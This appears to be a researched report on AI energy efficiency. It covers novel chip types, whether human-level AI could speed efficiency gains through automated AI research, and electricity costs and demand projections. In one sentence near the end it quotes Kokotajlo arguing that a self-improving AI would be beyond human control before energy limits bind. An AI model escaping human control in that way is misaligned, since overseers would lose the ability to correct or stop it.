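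IBM's NorthPole is the best test of whether a brain-inspired chip can save energy on language models, because the company has measured both the chips and a complete system. Each chip has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, most of it spread among the cores. A model's parameters stay in this memory, so the system never fetches them from separate memory chips.

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a 3-billion-parameter model run on 16 NorthPole cards and on several Nvidia processors. The energy figures below are derived from these results and count only the processor cards.

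| Processor | Users served together | Energy per token | Time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1.7 J | 2.5 ms |
| H100 | 16 | 0.21 J | 4.8 ms |
| L4 | 64 | 0.052 J | 46 ms |
| NorthPole | 28 | 0.024 J | 1.0 ms |

The 73-fold advantage in energy efficiency reported in the paper's abstract comes from comparing NorthPole with an H100 serving one user. Against the L4, a low-power Nvidia processor, serving 64 users, the advantage is only 2.2-fold, though NorthPole is much faster. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure the Nvidia processors' power at each batch size, so they used one value throughout, which probably overstates the energy those processors use when serving one user. NorthPole also calculated with 4-bit numbers, while the Nvidia processors used 16-bit numbers for part of the work.

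A year later, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, measured a complete system running an 8-billion-parameter model. The system had 84 cards in six servers, drew 10 kilowatts and generated about 10,300 tokens a second. That is 0.97 joules per token, 40 times the earlier figure, for a model less than three times as large.

Much of the increase comes from the servers and fans, which the earlier figure left out. Each of the six servers draws 615 W while idle, for a total of 3.7 kW, and the fans add to that. If each card draws the 50 W that IBM allotted to it, the cards account for only 42% of the total. Making them 1,000 times as efficient would cut the system's energy use by a factor of 1.7 if nothing else changed. The larger model also used 8-bit numbers for some of its work and needed more than five times as many cards.

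DeBole and colleagues didn't test Nvidia processors on the same model. If energy rises in proportion to a model's size, an H100 serving 16 users would need about 0.6 joules per token, and an L4 serving 64 would need about 0.14, not counting the energy used by the rest of their servers. So the complete NorthPole system probably doesn't clearly use less energy than conventional processors that serve many users at once, although it answers faster. NorthPole has room to improve, because IBM makes it with an older manufacturing process than Nvidia's.

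The main obstacle is the small memory on each chip, which has to hold each user's conversation as well as the model. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the maximum conversation length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the system could serve only 14 users instead of 28, and its output halved. Coding agents often work with far longer texts. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B would need 440 cards in 28 servers, even though it uses only a small part of its parameters at a time.

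### Light

An optical processor represents numbers by the brightness of light. It multiplies by sending a beam through a component that dims the beam by a set amount. Detectors then add up the light from several beams. An electronic chip uses much of its energy to charge wires, and light can carry the numbers without doing this.

In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor had run standard networks for recognising images and classifying text. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 W, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with a peak of 1.4 trillion per joule for an H100. Lightmatter showed that light can run real AI programs with good accuracy, but has not yet shown that it saves energy.

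Optical processors are difficult to make efficient because their parameters and inputs are stored in electronic memory, and converting these into light and the results back into numbers takes energy. Optical components are also thousands of times larger than transistors. Light may be useful sooner for carrying data between chips, since data centres already use it over longer distances.

### Random noise

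Some AI programs, especially image generators, work by drawing random samples. A digital chip has to calculate random numbers, while a thermodynamic or probabilistic chip gets them from the heat in its circuits. Each circuit flips between 0 and 1, and a voltage sets how often it is in each state. Connections between the circuits make some combinations more likely than others. The designer chooses the connections so that the likely combinations correspond to, say, realistic pictures.

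Researchers at Extropic estimated in 2025 that such a chip could generate small pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor. They based this estimate on a model of the chip's circuits, not on a finished chip doing the task. Normal Computing has made a physical chip, CN101, which is presented in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. An earlier Normal Computing prototype had eight connected circuits and could invert small grids of numbers, a common step in statistics.

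No one has shown that these chips can run a large language model. Such models use randomness to pick the next token, but that step is a tiny part of their computation. The rest is matrix multiplication, which should give the same result each time. A chip that used less energy only for the random choice would save almost nothing overall, so these companies need a different kind of language model or a way to do the multiplications with noise as well.

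### Superconducting and reversible machines

Superconducting computers replace the transistor with a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors. Switching a junction takes about 2 × 10^-19 joules, roughly 1/200 of what an advanced transistor uses. But the machine must be kept at about 4 kelvin. In theory, removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes at least 74 joules of work, and real refrigerators need several hundred. At 400 joules of work per joule of heat, each switch would use 8 × 10^-17 joules in total, more than the transistor.

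Engineers can recover some of the advantage by switching the junctions gradually. In 2021 researchers at Yokohama National University reported a processor that works this way, with about 20,000 junctions. They estimated that the technology could be 80 times as efficient as advanced transistors, even after counting the energy used for cooling. Their processor worked on 4-bit numbers and didn't run AI. Superconducting memory is also far less dense than ordinary memory, which is a serious drawback for models with billions of parameters.

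Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less energy than any conventional computer. The startup Vaire Computing is trying to build them from ordinary transistors. Its circuits pass electrical energy back and forth instead of turning it all into heat at each step. In 2025 the company reported a test chip that recovered part of its energy. The company aims to improve energy efficiency 4,000-fold, which it expects to take 10 to 15 years.

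The physicist David Wolpert doubts that the approach can work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he argues that a reversible computer must erase everything it has stored before anyone can use it again, which wipes out the savings. But Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that such a machine can copy its result and then run backwards, undoing the intermediate steps instead of erasing them. Only the input and the result remain to be erased. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a grid of a million numbers takes a million multiplications but leaves only 1,000 results, so the remaining erasures could be a small part of the work. However, running backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and each step has to be slow to save energy. Vaire's difficulties are therefore more likely to come from speed and cost than from Wolpert's objection.

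### Chips built for a single model

An ordinary chip loads a model's parameters as data, so it can run any model that fits. A company can instead build one model's parameters into the circuit. That chip never has to fetch them, and multiplying by a fixed number takes fewer transistors than multiplying by a number that can change.

The startup Taalas announced such a chip in February 2026 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user and needs a tenth of the power of conventional systems. If its card draws 250 W, it uses about 0.015 joules per token. By a rough calculation, an H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model for a single user needs 1.7 joules per token, over 100 times as much. But the H100's arithmetic alone takes about 0.011 joules per token, so with a very large batch it could in principle come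 close to the Taalas chip. Building in the parameters mainly provides the energy efficiency of batching without needing many users.

The obvious drawback is that the model can't change. Software improvements seem to cut the energy needed for a given score about threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage would last only about two years against newer models on ordinary chips. Taalas says it can produce a chip for a new model in two months, which would reduce this problem. The company concedes that the very short numbers used in its first chip made the model's answers somewhat worse. Leading models are at least a hundred times larger than Llama 3.1 8B and would need many such chips.

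### A projection and the companies' claims

Katti and colleagues expect analog and in-memory neuromorphic chips to become 10 to 100 times as energy efficient over the next 10 to 20 years. If conventional chips kept improving by 29% a year, they would become 13 times as efficient in 10 years and about 160 times in 20. Neuromorphic chips that met the projection would therefore continue the current trend after ordinary transistors stop improving, but would not speed it up. The baseline for the projection is also chips made with a 28-nanometre process, several generations older than the H100's, so conventional chips have already achieved some of the gain.

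Unconventional AI, founded in September 2025 by Naveen Rao, aims to make chips that are 1,000 times as energy efficient as current ones. *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’* (최, 2026), a profile in a South Korean newspaper, reports that Rao sees the brain's 20 W as proof that such efficiency is possible. In Sourcery's *Brain-Inspired AI Chips*, he calls it "a bit embarrassing" that AI uses megawatts and "not handfuls of watts", but he compares only power use and doesn't account for how much work AI and the brain each do with it.

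Rao's company raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. It plans to build chips that use oscillators, circuits that swing back and forth and influence one another until they settle into a pattern that represents the answer. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the company's first model, Un-0, produced images comparable to those of leading image generators, but the model ran on a simulation of the hardware. Nellis reported in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* that the company had made one test chip and nearly finished a second by late October. The company has not published a measurement of either chip's energy use, so the 1,000-fold figure remains a goal.

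Investors have backed the same idea elsewhere. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that Flourish, which studies real neurons to copy them, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The company promises AI that runs on as much power as a laptop. The investors evidently think a large gain is possible and would be valuable, but they can profit from a bet like this even if they consider success unlikely.

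### Why new chips need new algorithms

Today's AI models and chips developed together. Transformers became popular partly because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well. Nvidia then added circuits for those multiplications, which made transformers even more attractive. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea can win because it suits the available chips rather than because it is the best. A new kind of chip that has to run transformers therefore competes with graphics processors at the task they do best.

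Some researchers design the model and the hardware together, as with the language model on Loihi 2. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) describes another example, an image generator made of connected oscillators or magnet-like units called spins. The connections stay the same for every type of picture, and an adjustable input to each unit selects the type, so a physical version would not need rewiring for each request. But an ordinary neural network still has to turn the units' final state into an image, and its energy use would limit the total saving.

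Katti and colleagues cite a proposal by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich to replace the calculations in transformers with look-up tables that respond to brief pulses. He claims this could cut the computing resources needed 10,000-fold. If such a method worked, however, conventional chips might achieve part of the saving too, and the new hardware would have to be more efficient than conventional chips using the same method.

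Most neuromorphic chips also can't train the models they run, so developers train them on graphics processors and then transfer them. Even adapting the finished 8-billion-parameter model to NorthPole's shorter numbers took eight H100s up to two weeks. Katti and colleagues add that programming tools for these chips are immature, and they doubt that data centres will soon install the chips in large numbers beside Nvidia's processors.

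Neuromorphic chips are expected to succeed first in robots, drones and sensors. These machines have little power to spare and can't rely on processing inputs in batches, and their models can be small enough to fit in a chip's own memory. Researchers have already used Intel's Loihi to control a small drone using input from its camera.

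## Whether human-level AI would speed up the gains

Better software and chips together already seem to cut the energy needed for a given test score about fourfold a year. Human-level AI here means AI able to do the work of the people who design models and chips. People who forecast that energy needs will fall sharply once human-level AI arrives expect the yearly gains to speed up, because AI could then do the research that makes AI more efficient. The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".

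Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this feedback could work. AI could write better software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. Building more chips doesn't save energy, because a thousand copies of a chip use as much energy per computation as one does. So the forecast depends on software and chip design, which improve at very different speeds.

### How long each route takes

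A company can change the software that runs a finished model within days or weeks, since it only has to test the new version and copy it to its machines. Changing the model itself usually means retraining it. Meta used about 31 million processor-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s, which is at least 80 days. Developing a new chip takes even longer than retraining a model.

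| Change | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Llama 3.1's largest version | about 80 days of training |
| New chip, existing kind of factory | Google's first AI chip | 15 months from design to use |
| New factory, existing kind of chip | TSMC's first plant in Arizona | more than 3 years from groundbreaking to volume production |
| New shape of transistor | The FinFET, which has a raised fin | more than 12 years from laboratory to shops |

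Google's 15 months was unusually quick, and Nvidia's data-centre generations have come about two years apart. Human-level AI could shorten the design work, but a silicon wafer still has to go through hundreds of manufacturing steps in order, which takes months. If a chip took 18 months to design and six months to manufacture, test and install, AI that made the design work ten times faster would cut the total from 24 months to about eight. Development of hardware built on other principles would speed up less, because engineers would first have to develop the manufacturing process.

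The need to replace old chips would delay the gains less than it might seem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of that capacity is less than a year old at any time.

### AlphaEvolve

Google has published the most detailed record of AI making AI more efficient. Its AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the highest-scoring ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports the following results.

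| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result | What Google measured |
|---|---|---|
| How data centres assign jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Capacity |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Routine 23% faster, training time down 1% | Time |
| A routine that transformers use to relate tokens to one another | Up to 32.5% faster | Time |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Unnecessary bits removed | No figure published |

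None of these figures measures energy use. If the chips draw the same power, 1% less training time saves 1% of the energy, or about 500 MWh on a 50,000 MWh training run. The 0.7% is harder to convert to energy because it comes from machines that had free processors but no free memory, or the reverse, and a machine draws more power once it has more work to do.

Making the routine 23% faster shortened training by only 1% because the routine accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

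The circuit is the only one of AlphaEvolve's four results that was meant to reduce power use, but Google's engineers found that their ordinary design software made the same improvement at a later stage. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now uses the system regularly in chip design and that a circuit the system proposed is part of the next generation of chips, but gives no energy figure for that circuit either. The system also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months.

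These savings are small compared with the general trend. If software cuts the energy needed for a given score to a third each year, it cuts it by 1% every three or four days, so AlphaEvolve's 1% was equal to less than a week of ordinary progress. But Google was improving code that experts had already tuned. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which suggests that there is more to gain where engineers have spent less effort.

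### The dispute over chip layout

Google also uses AI to arrange the blocks of circuits on a chip. A good layout saves energy by shortening the wires between connected blocks. *Computers Making Computers* describes the method, later named AlphaChip. Google's researchers first trained a neural network for 48 hours on 10,000 designs to predict a layout's wire length and congestion. They then trained it on the new chip for six hours. The result matched or beat a human team's layout for an existing Google chip on area, wire length and power.

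Other chip designers have disputed this. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported that older techniques often did better, including one that makes random changes and keeps mostly the helpful ones. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped the pretraining and used far less computation. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated the criticisms and let the paper stand.

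Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek extended the method and improved the power use of its own chips. But even if Google's claims are all correct, better layout can't save much energy. Wires account for up to about half of a chip's energy use, so shortening all of them by 5% would save at most about 2.5% of the total.

### From 3-fold to 52-fold

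Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

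Anthropic warns against treating this as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The energy saving is probably smaller than the 52-fold speed-up, because slow code often leaves a processor waiting, and a waiting processor draws less power. If the processor drew 200 W running the original code and 700 W running the improved code, energy use would fall about 15-fold.

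AI has done much worse on code that people had already improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as they can on eight H100s. Since the score and the chips stay the same, the time is a fair guide to energy. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's full-time work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent record. AI agents have contributed little to the speedrun so far.

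Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to climb for the rest. On this model, a 52-fold gain on untuned code and a tiny gain on tuned code are what one would expect from the same agent. A better robot reaches higher branches, so the model doesn't rule out large gains later, but it does mean that one can't forecast how efficient AI will become by scaling the 52-fold gain.

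### How much of the research AI already does

AI's role in research is growing fast by the companies' own published measures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

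Both figures show how much the researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without it, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Its engineers also merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but people can't review it that quickly, so review is now the bottleneck.

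Choosing what to try next may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path and prompted Claude to suggest a next step. A second copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, rated Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. So Claude is getting better at catching mistakes, but on this evidence it would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

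In its September 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. If the researchers do produce four times as much, most of the extra output has not yet led to faster progress.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off a chain reaction. If it made researchers twice as productive and then improved no further, efficiency would rise faster for a while, but the pace wouldn't keep increasing. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would accelerate even if companies stopped adding people and chips. In their model this happens if

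(return to research) × (research gain per point of AI capability) × (capability gain from better software) > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining scores from many tests. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort companies put into research, which makes the return to research about 1. The index rises about 6.5 points whenever effective computation grows 2.7-fold. The product of the return, these 6.5 points and the productivity gain per point therefore exceeds 1 if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

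For example, tripling the efficiency of the software raises the index by about seven points. Since ideas get harder to find, achieving the next tripling just as quickly takes about three times as much research effort. If each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points nearly triple it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at about 9% a point, based on the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported and the 16 points that Claude gained over roughly the same period. At that rate, seven points would less than double the effort, so progress would slow without more people and chips.

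The paper concludes that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself at present but is getting stronger. The 9% figure is probably too high, because it relies on what staff said about their own productivity. The threshold may also be too high. Another estimate in the paper has software efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But effort may also be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation does little to settle the question, but it does show what companies would need to publish for anyone to settle it.

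### The case for and against acceleration

Energy efficiency is an unusually suitable problem for AI systems that do research, because an automatic test can measure it. An agent that rewrites a routine can find out within minutes whether the new version still gives the right answer and how long it takes to run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and they give faster inference as an example. The energy used by a given model could therefore fall quickly even if AI remained poor at work that is harder to judge.

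But many of the easily tested improvements can bring only limited gains. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed on that chip. The larger gains come from new kinds of models and better training, and researchers have to train models to test those.

Those experiments need computation. If researchers spend half of a project's time waiting for experiments to run, thinking infinitely fast would only double its pace. Human-level AI could choose better experiments, but it would also compete with them for chips, since it needs chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues report that economists have tried to estimate how far extra thinking can replace experiments, but that the results are inconclusive.

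Some improvements also work only in large models. The same paper cites research that put the yearly gain in training efficiency at 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Running human-level AI on 100 W probably requires a small model, which would benefit less from such improvements. Human-level AI could look specifically for methods that help small models, which human researchers have had less reason to do while companies kept adding chips.

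In a 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computation, which counts both chips and software, would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Both groups answered before the rapid spread of coding agents in 2026, so their estimates may now be too low.

### From 1 kilowatt to 100 watts

Suppose the first AI able to do an experienced programmer's whole job draws 1 kW while it works. To work at the same speed on 100 watts, about what a human body uses, it would have to become ten times as efficient.

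In one scenario, only the software improves, at the recent rate of about threefold a year. The system's power falls to 333 W after one year and 111 W after two, and reaches 100 W after 2.1 years.

The other scenario adds better chips to the same software gains. Chips already in development raise efficiency by 30% each year. AI starts designing chips immediately, but the first of them arrive after three years, and from then on chips improve as much in one year as they used to in two. In this scenario, the system draws 256 W after one year and reaches 100 W after 1.7 years, before any AI-designed chips are ready.

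| Yearly gain from software | Software only | With new chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold, the low end of current estimates | 6.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold, the recent rate | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 9-fold, if AI doubles the pace | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |
| 3-fold, but stopping after a total gain of 4-fold | never | 3.2 years |

At the recent rate, the tenfold saving would take about two years even if human-level AI didn't speed up the research, so a saving of that size would not show that it had. Doubling the pace of software progress would achieve the saving about a year sooner. But the recent rate was measured on exam questions and mathematics problems, and the evidence for programming work is much weaker. The rate also comes from years in which companies tripled their research effort annually. If their budgets stopped growing and AI didn't make up the difference, the 1.4-fold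 row would be a better guide.

New chips matter most when software gains are slow or run out. They also matter more if the first system needs far more than 1 kW, which is likely if its developers care mainly about capability. A system that starts at 100 kW would take 6.3 years to reach 100 W with software gains alone at the recent rate, and 4.7 years with new chips as well. But chips designed by AI would get it there only about four months sooner than chips that kept improving at today's pace.

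## What large efficiency gains would change about cost and electricity use

If engineers cut the power of a human-level system from 1 kW to 100 W, the electricity for an hour's work would fall from 10 cents to 1 cent, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both amounts are tiny compared with a person's hourly wage, so some people who have followed the debate about the brain's efficiency think the difference hardly matters.

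### Electricity as a minor cost

Byrnes first wrote that a machine could draw 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less in electricity than the Massachusetts minimum wage, which was then $14.25 an hour. He had assumed a 12 W brain, so the machine would draw 120 kW and cost $12 an hour to power. A reader questioned the 12 W figure, and with a 20 W brain the cost would have been $20 an hour. Byrnes therefore lowered the multiple to 1,000, which gives his figure of $2 an hour for a 20 kW machine. For a 20 W brain, the machine's electricity would cost as much as the minimum wage at about 7,000 times the brain's power.

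The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that capability and speed matter more than energy efficiency. In a reply to Cannell, he asked who would care if an AI used 10,000 times as much energy per computation as von Neumann, provided it was smarter in every way and thought 1,000 times faster. Such an AI would draw 200 megawatts and use $20,000 of electricity an hour. But it would do 1,000 hours of thinking in that hour, so each hour of thought would cost $20.

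Kokotajlo points out in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that aircraft worked without coming close to the energy efficiency of birds. His data suggest that powered flight arrived when engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight. He also explains why evolution would favour an efficient brain even if a wasteful one could think just as well. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile and be harder to give birth to, and a data centre has none of these problems. He calls the history of flight only weak evidence about AI because it is a single case.

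Cannell largely agreed with Kokotajlo about the first human-level systems. Both thought that needing 100 or 1,000 times the brain's power wouldn't stop anyone from building them, but needing a billion times as much would. At that level, one system would draw 20 gigawatts and cost $2 million an hour to run.

The AI industry's spending also suggests that electricity is a minor cost. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 485 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $49 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Companies invested $565 billion in data centres that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

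An H100 that cost $30,000 and ran for four years would use about $6,000 of electricity, including its share of the electricity for cooling and other equipment. A new chip that cost the same but needed a hundredth of the power would save its owner only about a sixth of the total. Software that cuts the computation for each task saves much more money, because it reduces both chip time and electricity use. Ho and colleagues also note that energy is a small part of the cost of computation, but that computation is quickly getting cheaper. If chip prices fall faster than energy use, electricity will become a larger share of the cost.

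### A billion systems

Energy matters more when there are many systems. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) starts with the cost of serving users in OpenAI's accounts, roughly $8 billion. If a quarter of that went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, OpenAI would be buying 20 TWh. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so OpenAI's share would be less than 0.1%. But Crooked Timber calls the growth needed to justify AI companies' valuations "staggering".

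To illustrate such growth, suppose there were a billion AI systems, each able to do a person's cognitive work at a person's speed. The world's 28,600 TWh of electricity a year averages about 3.3 terawatts (TW), or 3,300 gigawatts.

| Power of each system | Power of a billion systems | Share of the world's 2025 electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 W, a brain | 20 GW | 0.6% |
| 100 W, a human body | 100 GW | 3% |
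| 1 kW, Cannell's estimate for 2021 hardware | 1 TW | 31% |
| 20 kW, Byrnes's example | 20 TW | about 6 times as much as the world used |

A system that draws 20 kW is cheap to run, but the world could not power a billion of them. Cannell made a similar point in reply to Byrnes. He put the world's electric power at under 5 TW, which would be enough for at most 250 million such systems even if people used electricity for nothing else.

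A billion systems would also do more work than a billion people, because machines can run day and night. About 240 million of them could replace a billion people working 40 hours a week. At 1 kW each, they would draw 240 GW, about 7% of the world's electricity.

One reader of Cannell's essay concluded that limited energy would halt a rapidly self-improving AI at roughly a billion brain-equivalents until it could expand the world's power supply. Kokotajlo replied that AI would be beyond human control long before then. He also doubted that energy use is a good measure of ability, since the staff of the rocket company SpaceX use about as much food energy as the same number of high-school students but can do far more.

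### Power, chips and memory in 2026

Byrnes predicted that the world would run out of graphics processors long before it ran out of electricity, because he thought making more chips would be much harder than making enough solar panels to power them. Evidence from 2026 partly supports him.

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA reports shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency expects the shortages to last for years and lowered its forecast of data-centre electricity use because of them. Chip packaging joins processors to their memory, so a shortage of it limits the supply of AI chips even when factories can make enough processors.

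Electricity is scarce mainly in particular places. Developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data-centre capacity than the local grids can currently support, and the IEA expects that some of it will never be built. Infobae reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection. These include power stations, batteries and large users of electricity, so the wait delays new supply as well as new demand.

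A company can avoid the queue and start work sooner by generating its own power. Willison quoted a June 2025 report that xAI had 35 gas turbines at its site in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI said it didn't need air-pollution permits for them because they were temporary. Such turbines add to local air pollution, though, and makers of power equipment are also struggling to meet demand.

Over a decade, generating enough electricity looks less difficult. The head of the IEA expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the previous ten. Much of this will be solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum output. If the new plants averaged a quarter of their maximum, they would supply 3,000 GW. A billion AI systems at 1 kW each would need a third of that, and they would compete for it with electric cars, air conditioning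 and all other uses.

In 2026, the supply of chips and memory limits the growth of AI almost everywhere, while power limits it wherever the grid has no spare capacity. More energy-efficient chips would ease the power limit, because a company could do more computing with the same grid connection. They would ease the shortage of chips and memory only if each chip also did more computing.

### The rebound effect

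A fall in the energy needed for each task doesn't have to reduce total electricity use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper steam power gave people more reasons to use it. Economists call the extra use that efficiency brings about the rebound effect. Total energy use follows a simple rule:

new energy use = old energy use × (growth in use / gain in efficiency)

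If AI becomes 100 times as efficient and people use it 100 times as much, energy use stays the same. Over ten years, use would have to grow by 58% a year to cancel the gain. Use could grow that much without any new users. Couch's median session with a coding agent used about 138 times as much energy as a typical chatbot query. Someone who replaced every query with such a session would still use 38% more electricity after a 100-fold gain in efficiency.

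How much an efficiency gain increases AI use depends on its source. A chip that only saves electricity barely changes the price of AI, so price alone gives customers little reason to use more. But if grid connections are scarce, companies can use the power they save to run more chips. Better software also saves chip time, so it can lower prices much further and is likely to increase use more.

Data centres' recent growth fits this pattern. Their electricity use rose 17%, from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 485 TWh in 2025, while the world's total electricity use rose 3%. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that use by AI-focused data centres grew even faster, although the power needed for each AI task was falling at a rate "unprecedented in energy history". If the energy per task fell to a quarter, as it seems to do each year for a given test score, these data centres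 must have run more than 4.7 times as many tasks for their electricity use to rise by more than 17%.

*Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), puts the 17% next to a chart of AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Use there had risen to several times its 2025 level by April 2026. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and some of its growth may have come from customers switching from other services. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) also describes energy per query falling quickly while new ways of using AI require more tokens.

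These figures show that use has grown faster than efficiency, but not how much of that growth efficiency caused. Models also became more capable, and investors paid for data centres in the hope of future customers. The 485 TWh also includes electricity for data centres that store files, stream video and run ordinary business software, so it is only a rough guide to AI's electricity use.

### Projections to 2030

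The IEA expects AI tasks to keep needing less power, but it thinks that more users and energy-intensive uses such as agents will continue to outweigh the savings. Earlier in 2026 it projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. In November it raised the projection to 1,000 TWh, which means growth of nearly 16% a year from 2025, close to the recent rate. AI-focused data centres account for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency assumes current and planned government policies.

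The IEA earlier projected that electricity use by AI-focused data centres would triple by 2030. The table shows how much AI use would have to grow for that to happen, depending on how fast the energy per task falls.

| Yearly fall in energy per task | Growth in use over five years |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, about the recent gain from chips alone | 11-fold |
| 2-fold | 96-fold |
| 4-fold, the recent estimate for a given test score | about 3,000-fold |

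It is hard to imagine people giving AI 3,000 times as many tasks of the same difficulty. More plausibly, they will give it harder and longer tasks, or efficiency gains will slow. If energy per task did fall fourfold a year but use grew only 100-fold, AI would need about a tenth as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. Projections of AI's electricity use therefore depend at least as much on demand as on chips.

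There is also evidence that the IEA's projection could be too low. It tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres whose estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. Tenfold growth in two years is more than threefold a year, compared with about 25% a year for tripling in five years. But these sites started from a small base, and the shortages the IEA describes would slow their growth.

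### If the energy needed fell sharply

Forecasters often use the amount of power data centres will have to estimate how many AI systems the world could run. A one-gigawatt power station could run 50,000 human-level systems at 20 kW each, a million at 1 kW or 10 million at 100 W. A forecast that assumes 20 kW would be too low by a factor of 200 if systems needed only 100 W. The IEA projects that all data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, which would be enough to run 1.1 billion 100 W systems all year.

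The supply of chips would still limit how quickly companies could add AI systems. If better software cut each system's power use to 100 W, companies could run most of the extra systems on processors they already had. If the saving came from a new kind of chip, manufacturers would have to make enough of them first, so the number of systems would grow more slowly.

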